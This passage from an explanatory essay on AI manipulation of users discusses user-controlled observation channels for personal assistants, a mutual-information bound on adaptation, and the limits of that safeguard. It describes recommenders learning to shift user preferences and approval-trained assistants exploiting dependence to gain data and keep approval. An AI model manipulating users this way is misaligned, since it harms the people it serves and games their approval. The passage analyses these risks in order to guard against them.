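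This remedy is a reason to model the person explicitly, because a recommender's designer needs some measure of a shift in preferences to penalize it. The recommender can learn to cause the shift without estimating the person's preferences.

### Letting the user control what the agent observes

Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, propose that users decide which sources of information a personal assistant can see, such as their calendar or sleep data, and can withdraw access later. If S is the user's state, H what the assistant has observed and A its action, then

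I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality means that the assistant can't adapt its actions to the user more closely than its observations allow. This limit applies to manipulation as well as help, so closing an observation channel can reduce both.

However, an agent may need very little information to target people. In the earlier example with 2% vulnerable users, identifying them exactly takes only 0.14 bits per user on average, while the answer to a yes-or-no question can carry a full bit. A user could therefore reveal enough through conversation alone. Restricting what the agent observes also doesn't change its reward, and the bandit that couldn't see Bob's preferences still learned to change them.

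Users may not know what they are revealing. Someone who shares sleep data, for example, may not expect the assistant to infer an illness from it. Withdrawing access has little effect if the assistant keeps such conclusions, so Talebirad and colleagues recommend that deletion also cover summaries and backups. They acknowledge that regular feedback can be a burden. Their evidence on how people use such control comes from one author, who used a prototype for six months without a comparison system. Daily logs fell from 24 in January to 9 in February and reached 31 in May.

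The assistant can also influence the decision about access. Talebirad and colleagues distinguish a user's immediate approval from their later judgement of whether an action was beneficial. They call wider access "extractive" if it doesn't improve that later judgement, which the assistant may never observe. A user who has come to depend on an assistant may approve of its replies and share more data. An assistant trained on approval can then use that data to keep the user's approval.
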